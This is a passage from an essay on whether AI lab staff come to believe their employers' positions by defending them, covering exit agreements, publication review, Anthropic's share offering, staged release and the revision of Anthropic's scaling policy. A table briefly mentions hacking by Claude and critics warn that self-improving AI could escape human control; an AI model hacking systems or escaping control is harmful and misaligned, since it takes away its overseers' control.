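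| Promotional talks by doctors | Yes | Yes, mostly scripted | Yes | Often | More prescribing; the part due to speaking is unknown |

The studies with the strongest causal evidence looked at people who never had to argue for their position. The doctors did have to argue, but the company chose and paid them, which makes the effect of arguing harder to isolate. The voting results give reason to doubt that a single act of commitment biases people for years, but they are much weaker evidence about someone who renews the commitment every month and has to find reasons for it each time.

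A drug company could run the missing experiment fairly easily. It would choose its speakers by lottery from doctors willing to give talks, and pay the rest the same fee for non-promotional work. An outside group would survey all of them anonymously before the first talk and again a year later, asking how well the drug works and how often it causes harm. Letting a random half of the speakers write their own slides would also show whether thinking up the arguments makes a difference.

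## Rules on what AI lab employees may say

A doctor who speaks for a drug company usually gets the company's slides, while an AI lab researcher on a podcast mostly chooses her own words. But her contract may forbid her to criticize the lab or reveal what she has seen there, and she may need a manager's approval before she submits a paper. She may also hold back a criticism that no rule forbids, because she expects her colleagues to resent it.

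Limits on what employees may say can make their advocacy one-sided. Suppose Ana can think of six good reasons for a release and four against it. Preparing for an interview takes her through both sides if she may discuss all ten, but if she may discuss only the six, she has little reason to work on the other four, and on the biased-scanning account her view should drift towards the release. Pressure to speak can also change her view. If her manager pushes her to praise a release she dislikes, she may either tolerate the conflict between her words and her beliefs or resolve it by changing her mind.

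### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company. She wrote that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it (quoted in Willison, 2024). People who refused to sign could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was often worth millions of dollars.

According to the online post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which reproduces some of the wording, signers had to keep the terms secret "now and forever" and accepted liability for all damages OpenAI might incur if they broke the agreement. The post dates these agreements to at least 2017. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the threat to equity dated from 2019, according to a Vox passage that Hasnain reproduces.

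OpenAI gave some people little time to decide whether to sign. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a blog post that quotes Piper's second story, mentions two cases in which the documents expired after seven days. When one former employee refused to sign and sought legal advice, the company told him it could prevent him from selling his shares. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused even though he expected to lose equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth.

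OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed. Piper then published documents from April 2023 that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and, according to Business Insider, bore Altman's signature. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to agree to the terms within 60 days to keep the shares. A signature doesn't prove that someone read every clause, but the letter stated the condition so plainly that it is hard to see how Kwon could have missed it.

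On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested equity. It also promised to remove the nondisparagement terms from its exit documents and released former staff from them "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported.

One former employee commented on the canaries post that OpenAI's message had freed them to criticize the company but not to mention the old agreement, so they asked for permission before saying anything. The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreement, and only five of them had publicly reported being released from it. Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024) reports that in August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to the head of a company about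 its protections for whistleblowers, questioning whether the federal government needed to intervene. It doesn't name the company, but the contracts it describes match OpenAI's.

A former employee who keeps quiet doesn't argue for anything, so most theories of self-persuasion predict little change in her beliefs. Millions of dollars in shares also gave her ample reason to sign. If anything, dissonance theory predicts a change in someone like Kokotajlo, who might become surer of his criticisms after risking so much to be free to voice them.

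But enforced silence can mislead the people who remain. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 50% chance that her lab's safety work is seriously flawed. If it is, each departing colleague has a 20% chance of criticizing it publicly, and if it isn't, a 5% chance. Ten colleagues leave and none of them complains. She should then lower her estimate to

0.8¹⁰ / (0.8¹⁰ + 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 15%.

If a contract had silenced all ten, their silence would be no evidence and she should have stayed at 50%. Because the contract was secret, she couldn't know that. She would make this mistake whether or not she defended the lab in public, so researchers surveying staff could easily mistake it for selection or self-persuasion.

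### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic also used nondisparagement agreements, but on less severe terms. After a critic raised the matter online in the summer of 2024, a cofounder replied that the company had never tied the agreements to vested equity. Anthropic had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The cofounder wrote that this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing them since 1 June.

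The cofounder also wrote that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. A former employee answered that their own agreement clearly forbade them to discuss its existence. Anthropic then said it had not meant to deny offering confidential agreements, and that anyone who had signed one could now say so. It released that former employee from the agreement completely. The cofounder promised others that the company would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

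Outsiders don't know how many people signed. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss, and one employee who resigned in 2023 said Anthropic had never offered them such an agreement. A startup founder in the same discussion said both clauses are standard in severance templates. Someone who refuses to sign typically loses a few weeks' or months' extra salary but keeps shares they have already earned, so Anthropic's agreements are a much weaker threat than OpenAI's. But a secret promise not to criticize the company misleads colleagues and outsiders even when refusing would have cost little.

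There appear to be no reports from 2025 or 2026 that either company has brought these terms back. Some former staff now criticize their old employer openly. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Other recent disputes have been about what current lab employees may publish.

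### Review before publication

Labs have good reasons to review what their staff publish. A paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards could help attackers, and one on training methods could help competitors. Readers may also take a paper with the company's name on it as the company's position, and a reviewer may catch mistakes. But the same reviewer can hold back a paper because it would embarrass the lab, and outsiders usually can't tell why a paper was held back.

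Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack machine learning systems, left Google DeepMind in 2025 after seven years at Google. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he writes that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his papers through regardless of the rules. He believes that security research should be open by default and that scientific papers should not contain publicity or legal hedging. He blames the leadership rather than his managers.

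Carlini chose not to publish the details of his complaints, so readers can't judge whether DeepMind had good reasons in any given case. He was also leaving for a competitor, Anthropic, when he wrote. He thought Anthropic would let him publish because it treats safety as something to share and keeps only its product work private. But he had received assurances that he wasn't sure others could get, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has likewise described the terms on which he joined the company. Other employees may therefore have less freedom to speak than well-known recruits do.

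An author who fights a reviewer over every sentence, as Carlini seems to have done, probably remembers what she wanted to write. An author who learns what reviewers accept and writes that from the start is at greater risk, because she no longer works out what she would have written otherwise. As with audience tuning, even an author who knows she softened a result to get it approved might later remember it as milder than it was.

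OpenAI's dispute with its economists was partly about which questions they should study. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* summarizes a Wired report in which four unnamed people said the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. One economist, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm" (eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*). He now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangers to the public (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*).

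OpenAI answered that it had only broadened the team's work. In a memo after Cunningham's departure, Kwon wrote that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. Both accounts could be true. An economist who spends most of the year on how AI could help workers will think of many reasons for optimism, even if nobody cuts anything from her papers. If self-persuasion comes from the arguments people work on, the choice of topics may affect their views more than the editing does.

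Miles Brundage, who led a team at OpenAI that advised on readiness for advanced AI, left the company in October 2024. Fortune (2024) noted that he was not the first person there to have trouble over research they wanted to publish.

### Anthropic's share offering

American securities law also limits what a company may say while it prepares to sell shares to the public. The limits are meant to stop it from promoting the shares outside the official documents, in which it is legally liable for false or misleading statements. *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*, a post by the Financial Samurai blogger, who owns Anthropic shares, explains that the limits are tightest before the company publicly files those documents and looser afterwards.

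Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement and had not yet set the number of shares or the price. It disclosed little else. It filed publicly on 26 October, so the strictest phase lasted almost five months. Its shares began trading on 19 November.

Unlike a nondisparagement agreement, these limits mainly restrain praise. An executive who would normally tell podcast hosts how well the company is doing has to be careful for a few months. If self-persuasion lasts only while people keep defending the company, it should weaken a little during that time. However, the company's lawyers and executives spend those months writing a long case for investing in it.

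Anthropic had to disclose risks in its prospectus, and Nolan reports that it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger to sound like a normal company. Both descriptions can be true, since a company can disclose a danger without emphasizing it much. Anthropic also warned in the filing that its position on AI safety might provoke a political backlash (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Employees who own shares therefore have a stated financial reason to be careful when they talk about extinction.

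Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the instructions it gave its staff during the offering, but they did not stop all uncomfortable statements. In September, before the public filing, two current employees publicly confirmed some of what the departing researcher had said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote that people there "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone (Fortune (2026)). But a senior researcher may feel safer saying such things than a new hire. Agreeing that AI is dangerous also fits the company's own message, so it is weaker evidence that employees can speak freely than criticism of a particular release would be.

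### Whistleblower protections

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of the law to the government or to a superior. It offers little protection to a researcher who thinks a release is legal but dangerous. SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that took effect in 2026, partly fills this gap. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, calls it far weaker than SB 1047, a bill that Anthropic opposed and the governor vetoed in 2024.

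SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Anthropic already had one in 2024 for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, and those reports went to one of its cofounders by default.

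SB 53's whistleblower section covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably leaves out an economist like Cunningham. It doesn't protect anyone who takes a concern to a journalist or podcast host, and it doesn't cover the more ordinary opinion that a release came a few months too early.

These protections may help catch serious dangers, but they will probably do little about self-persuasion, because someone who confidentially reports a danger to the attorney general can still keep giving only the company's side in interviews.

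### Informal pressure and what each restriction does to belief

Even without a rule, staff may hold back criticism. A former OpenAI employee who now works at METR commented on the canaries post that the threat to equity had never affected their decisions, and that they had assumed the agreement didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. They said other concerns restrained them more, and thought the same was true of many other researchers. One concern was that most criticism based on inside knowledge would break a nondisclosure agreement. Another was that labs might become less keen to collaborate or make life harder for a critic's colleagues. Many researchers also wanted people to see them as neutral experts, not campaigners.

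This is one person's experience, but it suggests that abolishing nondisparagement agreements would leave much of the silence in place. The theories also differ on whether informal pressure is worse for people's beliefs than a formal ban. On the dissonance and self-perception accounts, an outside excuse for what people say protects their beliefs. On the biased-scanning account, the effect depends on which arguments they work on. The entries in the table are inferences from these accounts, as nobody appears to have tested them in a lab.

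| Restriction | Public speech | Belief, if an excuse protects it | Belief, if the arguments people work on matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on criticism | Praise or silence | Little change, because the contract explains the silence | Change in those who keep defending the company, little in those who say nothing |
| Approval before publication | Fewer awkward findings | Little change while authors know that a reviewer made them cut something | Change once authors stop pursuing findings they expect a reviewer to reject |
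| Informal pressure against criticism | Milder or rarer criticism | Most change, because people can't point to a rule | Change if they also stop discussing their doubts in private |
| Pressure to speak in support | More praise than people privately endorse | Little change after a plain order, more after a friendly request | Change if they have to prepare their own case |

If having an excuse for what they say protects employees from self-persuasion, informal pressure is the most dangerous. When Ana leaves a worry out of an interview without being told to, she may conclude that it wasn't very important, while a colleague who left it out because of his contract has no reason to think so. But reminding participants that they had a choice made no difference in the 39-laboratory experiment, which makes the last column of the table somewhat more plausible than the one before it.

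Confidentiality rules may affect what employees believe, even when the rules have an innocent purpose. Suppose an employee's strongest doubt about a release comes from an unpublished test result. Even at a lab that welcomes criticism, she can't mention the result on a podcast. Over a dozen interviews, she would practise answering every published objection but never the one that worries her most.

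## The public record of lab staff defending release and scaling decisions

Since at least 2019, AI lab staff have defended their employers' decisions in blog posts, interviews and online arguments. Most of these statements are dated, so anyone can compare what a person said before and after a decision. But the statements alone don't show whether someone who makes the same case for five years is convinced for good reasons, is following the company's strategy, or has persuaded herself.

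Outsiders can learn more from a change of position, because they can check whether new evidence preceded it and whether colleagues who never speak in public also changed their views. Concessions help a little too, because someone who is only reciting the company's line has little reason to volunteer drawbacks and mistakes. But admitting a few small mistakes can also be a good tactic.

### Staged release and iterative deployment

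Staged release means publishing a model in steps, often with a smaller or restricted version first, to watch for harm. The best argument for it is that a lab can't take back a model once outsiders have copies. Suppose a full release has a 10% chance of causing 100 units of harm, and a limited trial would reveal the danger in time in 60% of the cases where it exists. The trial costs 2 units in delay. Releasing everything at once then has an expected cost of 0.10 × 100 = 10, while releasing in stages costs

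0.10 × 0.40 × 100 + 2 = 6.

With these numbers, the trial is worth running only if the chance of harm is above about 3.3%. A researcher should therefore want the trial if they put the chance at 5%, but not if they put it at 3%. The debating tournaments suggested a shift of about 2 points from arguing one side, so even a modest bias could reverse the decision when the estimate is close to that threshold.

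Iterative deployment is OpenAI's policy of releasing successive systems so that developers and society learn from their use. Its supporters can argue that no lab can foresee everything millions of users will try, and that it is better to find a problem in a weak system than in a strong one. If progress is gradual, each system is good practice for the next. A lab that withheld its models would miss these lessons and might then release a far more powerful one into a world that isn't ready for it.

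Staged release and iterative deployment both involve learning from limited exposure, but a lab using staged release holds back the current model until the first steps look safe, while one using iterative deployment releases it partly to make the next model safer. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little between them, but he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, objected that gradual releases may expose the public to harmful capabilities before anyone has fixed them.

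### The dispute over GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. It withheld the full model and the source code because it feared misuse, and gave a few news outlets limited access to a demo. Many academics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI later released a partial version, and then the full model months after that.

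In early 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person) to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, the only way to practise for it was to treat weak systems as if they were dangerous, and OpenAI gave GPT-2 as its example. It now expected gradual progress, and so preferred iterative deployment.

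OpenAI's passage about its caution over GPT-2 seems to have existed in two versions. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes OpenAI as calling its caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power, while Nolan quotes "outsized caution". The first version comes closer to calling the GPT-2 decision a mistake.

Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI the previous October, praised most of the statement but accused the company of rewriting history. He wrote on X that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He said no part of the decision had depended on expecting a sudden leap. He also worried that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would "just keep shipping" unless people with concerns had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

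Both sides agree that OpenAI held back the full model because it feared misuse, but they disagree about why it thought so much caution was appropriate. Brundage is the better witness on this point because he took part in the discussions. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's request for comment, so it is unclear whether the person who wrote the passage had been involved in 2019 or had asked people who were.

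Brundage's memory may also be biased. According to Weights & Biases' *An Interview With Miles Brundage From OpenAI*, he helped devise the release strategy, and he discussed his work publicly while at the company. In Tversky and Marsh's experiments, people who wrote a slanted account of events later remembered the events in line with that account. Someone who had explained the GPT-2 decision as a careful, practical response to misuse might therefore forget a colleague's speculation about sudden leaps. The same bias could have affected OpenAI in the opposite direction. Staff who have spent years defending fast releases have a reason to remember the slow one as a product of outdated theory. Internal messages from early 2019 would be better evidence than either account.

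OpenAI did have new evidence before it changed its view of the decision. GPT-2 turned out to be weak by later standards, and by OpenAI's account, the fears of misuse were excessive. But when the risk of harm is 10%, the harm doesn't happen nine times out of ten, and in the example above the trial was still the right choice. The outcome also can't show what people were thinking in 2019.

It is unclear whether staff who never spoke publicly changed their minds. Many of the most worried had left by then, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had told Fortune that nearly half of the staff who once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI were gone. Brundage wrote that if he were still at OpenAI, he would be asking why the post took this form. His absence shows how a company's account of its past can change because people leave, even if no one remembers it differently.

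Conceding that it had been too cautious did OpenAI little harm, since the concession supports its policy of releasing more. Trager thought the company might be preparing justifications for future actions. Learning, selection and strategy together can explain the new account without self-persuasion, though some of the people who wrote it may well have persuaded themselves. New employees who learn the company's history from this account may come to believe it without ever having defended it.

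### The race to the top

"Race to the top" is Anthropic's argument that a safety-minded company at the frontier can raise the standards of the whole industry. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. The strongest version of the argument starts from the claim that other companies will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. If Anthropic shows that careful development can also be profitable, customers, recruits and regulators can demand the same from its rivals. On this argument, Anthropic has to keep scaling because rivals copy only companies they have to compete with, and because some safety research requires the most capable models.

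Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an October 2026 post that these forces are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier, and that he had learned this repeatedly (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). A month later, a company spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried to "make safety something on which AI companies compete".

Some outsiders remember Anthropic taking a more cautious position earlier. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post about Anthropic's safety rules, one critic wrote that he had understood Anthropic to have promised not to advance AI capabilities, and that many employees disputed that it had broken such a promise. Another commenter wrote that Amodei had told early investors the company would not advance the frontier. If he did, his later lesson about the value of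 being at the frontier was also a change of position, and a commercially convenient one, though that doesn't make it false.

Critics and supporters of Anthropic's strategy mostly disagree about quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic. The company might lower that by 3 points by setting an example that makes rivals more careful, but it might also raise it by competing with them and making everyone hurry. Its strategy reduces risk only if the hurry adds less than 3 points. An employee who defends the company will naturally spend more time thinking of safety practices that rivals copied than of releases that rivals rushed.

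In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) seriously tries to present both sides. CA23 writes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success gives it influence over policy. But CA23 thinks the company's actual plan is to build the most capable AI it can still control, then pause and spend its lead on safety research. The plan depends on that lead, which CA23 expects to be shorter than a month.

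### Anthropic's policy on pausing

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2023, set out which safeguards the company would need as its models became more dangerous. Many people understood it as a promise to stop training or releasing models if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped that implied promise in February 2026. The new version includes recommendations for the whole industry, regular reports on the risk from Anthropic's models, and a "roadmap" of safety goals.

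Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it the same day on the Effective Altruism Forum. In Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he presents the views as his own. He had helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and METR's introduction to them already included an escape clause that let a company keep scaling if its competitors' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else. The company would have to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

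Karnofsky now thinks this clause assumed too clear a line between safe and dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections, called ASL-3, because it could no longer show convincingly that a model's risk was low. More than nine months later, after running a large randomized trial and doing other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects AI companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where a company that paused alone would seem to be raising a false alarm.

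Karnofsky's other main worry was the next level of safeguards, which would probably have required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers. Its leaders thought its models might need this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do it that fast without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down about as much. He thinks some rival companies would see such a pause as an opportunity. Anthropic gives a similar reason in the policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*: if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

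### What caused the change

Karnofsky writes that he pushed for the revision mainly because of design flaws in the old policy. He denies that today's models had become very dangerous, or that people had only just realized that strong regulation was unlikely, so new evidence doesn't seem to have started his push. This counts somewhat in his favour, because new evidence would have been the easiest excuse for dropping a promise.

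The order of events is less reassuring, because Karnofsky took his position before the months in the grey zone. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change in February. He had already advised the company for some time and may have seen the problems coming. But later events would have seemed to him to confirm his view whether he was right early or had settled on it and then noticed mainly the events that supported it.

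Another defender of the new policy gave a different main reason in the LessWrong comments. He wrote that the original approach had always depended on voluntary policies turning into regulation, which was now extremely unlikely. Karnofsky also thinks regulation is unlikely, but calls this old news. Although the two explanations are compatible, people who had simply followed the same evidence would probably agree more closely on which part of it mattered. The difference also makes it less likely that the two were repeating agreed talking points.

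Karnofsky had publicly promoted the old approach since 2023, so self-persuasion would, if anything, have kept him attached to it. In Kiesler's experiments, people who had openly endorsed a view became harder to talk out of it. Karnofsky told critics that his position had hardly changed, because he had always hoped conditional promises would lead to regulation and had always mentioned escape clauses. His earlier writing supports much of this. When one commenter quoted his statement that companies would delay a model "if needed", Karnofsky cited a passage in the same report that would let a company stop complying if a less careful rival was about to overtake it.

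Other employees seem to have presented the policy differently. The critic who remembered a promise about capabilities wrote that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Odysseus was bound to keep him from giving in to the Sirens. He added that Karnofsky had been clear and consistent with him. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and that he couldn't recall encountering such claims himself.

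If the critic is right, those employees are a more interesting case for self-persuasion than Karnofsky is. They had described the policy as binding in conversations, and then their employer said it should never have seemed binding. Some may have changed their minds about whether the policy was sensible, and some may have come to remember it as more flexible than they once described it. Nobody appears to have asked them. Hiring may also have shifted opinion among staff, since most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many of the more than 5,000 people who now work there never heard the original case for pausing.

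Karnofsky writes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it would pause alone, that he and others overestimated how much tests would reveal, and that he had put too much emphasis on preventing the theft of models. Most of these concessions support his conclusion that the old policy was too rigid. But he also admits that the roadmap may motivate staff less than the threat of a pause did, and that outside review should ideally start sooner than the policy requires. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, and has a private document describing them. Someone who was only repeating the company's position would probably have left out these last three points.

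Karnofsky's most useful admission is that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the capabilities relevant to the next risk threshold or that the safeguards were on track. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed that threshold, its own policy would have required a pause or a slowdown. He doesn't think the pressure led his colleagues to make unreasonable judgements. But the advisers in Chen and Gesche's experiment also seem to have thought their recommendations were fair, so his confidence is weak evidence that the judgements were reasonable.

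When Anthropic removed the automatic pause, it had one less reason to understate risks in its reports. The change also made the reports matter less, because a finding of high risk no longer commits the company to stopping. Anthropic could instead have kept the pause and had outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky favours outside review but considers it experimental, partly because suitable reviewers often have social or financial ties to Anthropic's staff.

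Critics offer less charitable explanations. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. A commenter pointed out that Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, would become a billionaire by marriage when the company went public. He had disclosed the marriage and his financial interest in 2023, while he was promoting stricter policies. This interest can't easily explain the change because he already had it then, though it grew as the company did.

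### Amodei's reply to Calvin

In October 2026, someone leaked a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law on AI. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, explained that the draft turned months-old proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted. He wrote that some of Amodei's newer ideas about pacing AI development were not ready to become policy (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

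Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, responded to Anthropic's explanation by listing nine things the company had done that he thought didn't fit its image. Amodei replied directly and at length. The table is based on Mowshowitz's summary of the exchange.

| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip team, $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business that began before he called for pacing the frontier |
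| The 2026 scaling policy, and a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules for models used inside the company | Necessary for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration, the remark "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill | The company could have handled these better |

Amodei also listed choices that had lost Anthropic money or political support. It had backed California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and he says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It had put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed its Mythos model, supported export controls on chips and refused to sell to companies based in China. It had also clashed with the US Department of War and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He thought these choices far outweighed Calvin's list.

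Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial and doesn't see a hidden scheme behind any of the choices, but he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The list is still evidence against the simplest cynical explanation, that the company only wanted to look safe, because it could have done that with smaller sacrifices. But a sincere leader would make these sacrifices whether he was right about the race to the top or had talked himself into believing in it. Having made sacrifices for a mission may also make it harder to doubt.

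Amodei chose the items on his own list, and a person defending his company will more easily remember when it did well. He did accept a third of Calvin's criticisms, which is more than most chief executives would do in public. The three he accepted all concern what the company told the public or Congress. He conceded nothing about how fast it builds AI or about the scaling policy.

Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the remark about second place better, but in the same reply he argued that Anthropic's strategy works far better from the frontier. He seems to regret the wording more than the idea, though if he still believes the idea, he has no reason to take it back.

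His position on pacing has also moved in the other direction. Eight months after Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause alone, he was publicly calling for frontier AI development to move at a managed pace. He probably wouldn't have done that if he had simply become more favourable to scaling each time he defended it. But a company gives up less by calling for everyone to slow down than by promising to stop by itself, and that call fits Anthropic's long-standing argument that it can't slow down alone.

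### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its safety reputation to win over investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the statement and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). By 24 November it had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

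Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the nonprofit's more specific charges include the February change to the scaling policy and lobbying to weaken safety bills. The signatories include AI safety researchers, Nobel laureates, people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and a few founders of other AI companies. Such different people are unlikely to have all adopted the view from one another, but they may also have signed for different reasons. Their agreement is some evidence of how Anthropic's conduct looks from outside, but few of them have any special knowledge of what its staff believe.

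The critics also make two accusations that are hard to reconcile. "Safety branding" suggests that Anthropic's leaders know the company is less safe than they claim. But Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told reporters that the signatories see the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". That is close to an accusation of self-persuasion, and it implies that the leaders mean what they say. Each accusation could be true of different people at the company, but nothing in the statement indicates which is true of more of them.

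Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed the statement and published his own critique, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, on the day of the listing (So8res, 2026). He accepts for the sake of argument that AI leaders can't stop the race and might run it more safely than their rivals, and he isn't sure what people in that position should do. But he thinks anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make the race seem necessary. He argues that, by that standard, Anthropic isn't acting sensibly even if its leaders' view of the world is correct.

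Soares's argument is harder for Anthropic to answer than a charge of hypocrisy, because he asks what the company has done to end the race, and its costly safety measures mostly make the race safer. Amodei could point to his call for pacing and his support for regulation. A commenter on Karnofsky's post had made a similar complaint in February. Karnofsky had agreed that society "can't leave this up to the companies", but only two thirds of the way through a long post, and the commenter wanted Anthropic to say so loudly and often.

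Soares also criticizes how Amodei talks about the danger. In September 2026, the television host Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei instead said that the concerns of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned, weren't mainly about Anthropic, a claim Coxon promptly denied. The closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

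Soares contrasts Amodei's televised description of the risk as "not all that high" with AI leaders' regular acknowledgement of a sizable chance of disaster. Amodei's belief may have softened after years of defending the company. But he was speaking a couple of months before a share offering, so he may have been fitting his words to the audience or to his lawyers' advice. Or his message may not have changed, since someone could call a 10% chance of human extinction "not all that high" even though most people would consider it sizable. Two dated percentages from him would show whether his stated estimate had fallen.

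## Evidence on what lab staff believe in private

Almost everything lab staff say in public, like Amodei's television answer, could be sincere or merely prudent. Private remarks, resignations, open letters and anonymous surveys are the main ways to find out which.

### Hidden views and changed views

The economist Timur Kuran developed the theory of preference falsification in the late 1980s and used it to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. In his account, people's public views may differ from their private ones. Candour can lose them a friend or a promotion, but most people also dislike misrepresenting themselves. They say what they think only if that discomfort outweighs what they would lose by being candid.

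Speaking candidly usually gets easier as more people do it, so one person speaking out can lead others to follow. Suppose ten employees all privately think a release was a mistake. The first will say so whatever the others do, the second will if one colleague already has, the third if two have, and so on. Once the first speaks, all ten eventually do. But if the second waits for two colleagues instead of one, only the first speaks, even though nobody's opinion has changed. The number of open critics is therefore an unreliable measure of how many people have doubts.

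Self-persuasion changes an employee's private view, whereas preference falsification only hides it. The difference should become visible when speaking candidly is less risky, for instance after she leaves the company. An employee who was hiding her doubts can then voice them at once, but one who talked herself out of them no longer has any to voice and would need time or new arguments to get them back.

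Kuran argued that when people hide their views, the arguments for those views drop out of discussion, and others form their beliefs without hearing them. If senior staff keep their worries about releases to themselves, a new employee who has never defended the company may honestly conclude that there is little to worry about.

### Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining AI models, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after a total of three years there and at OpenAI. In posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He reported that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

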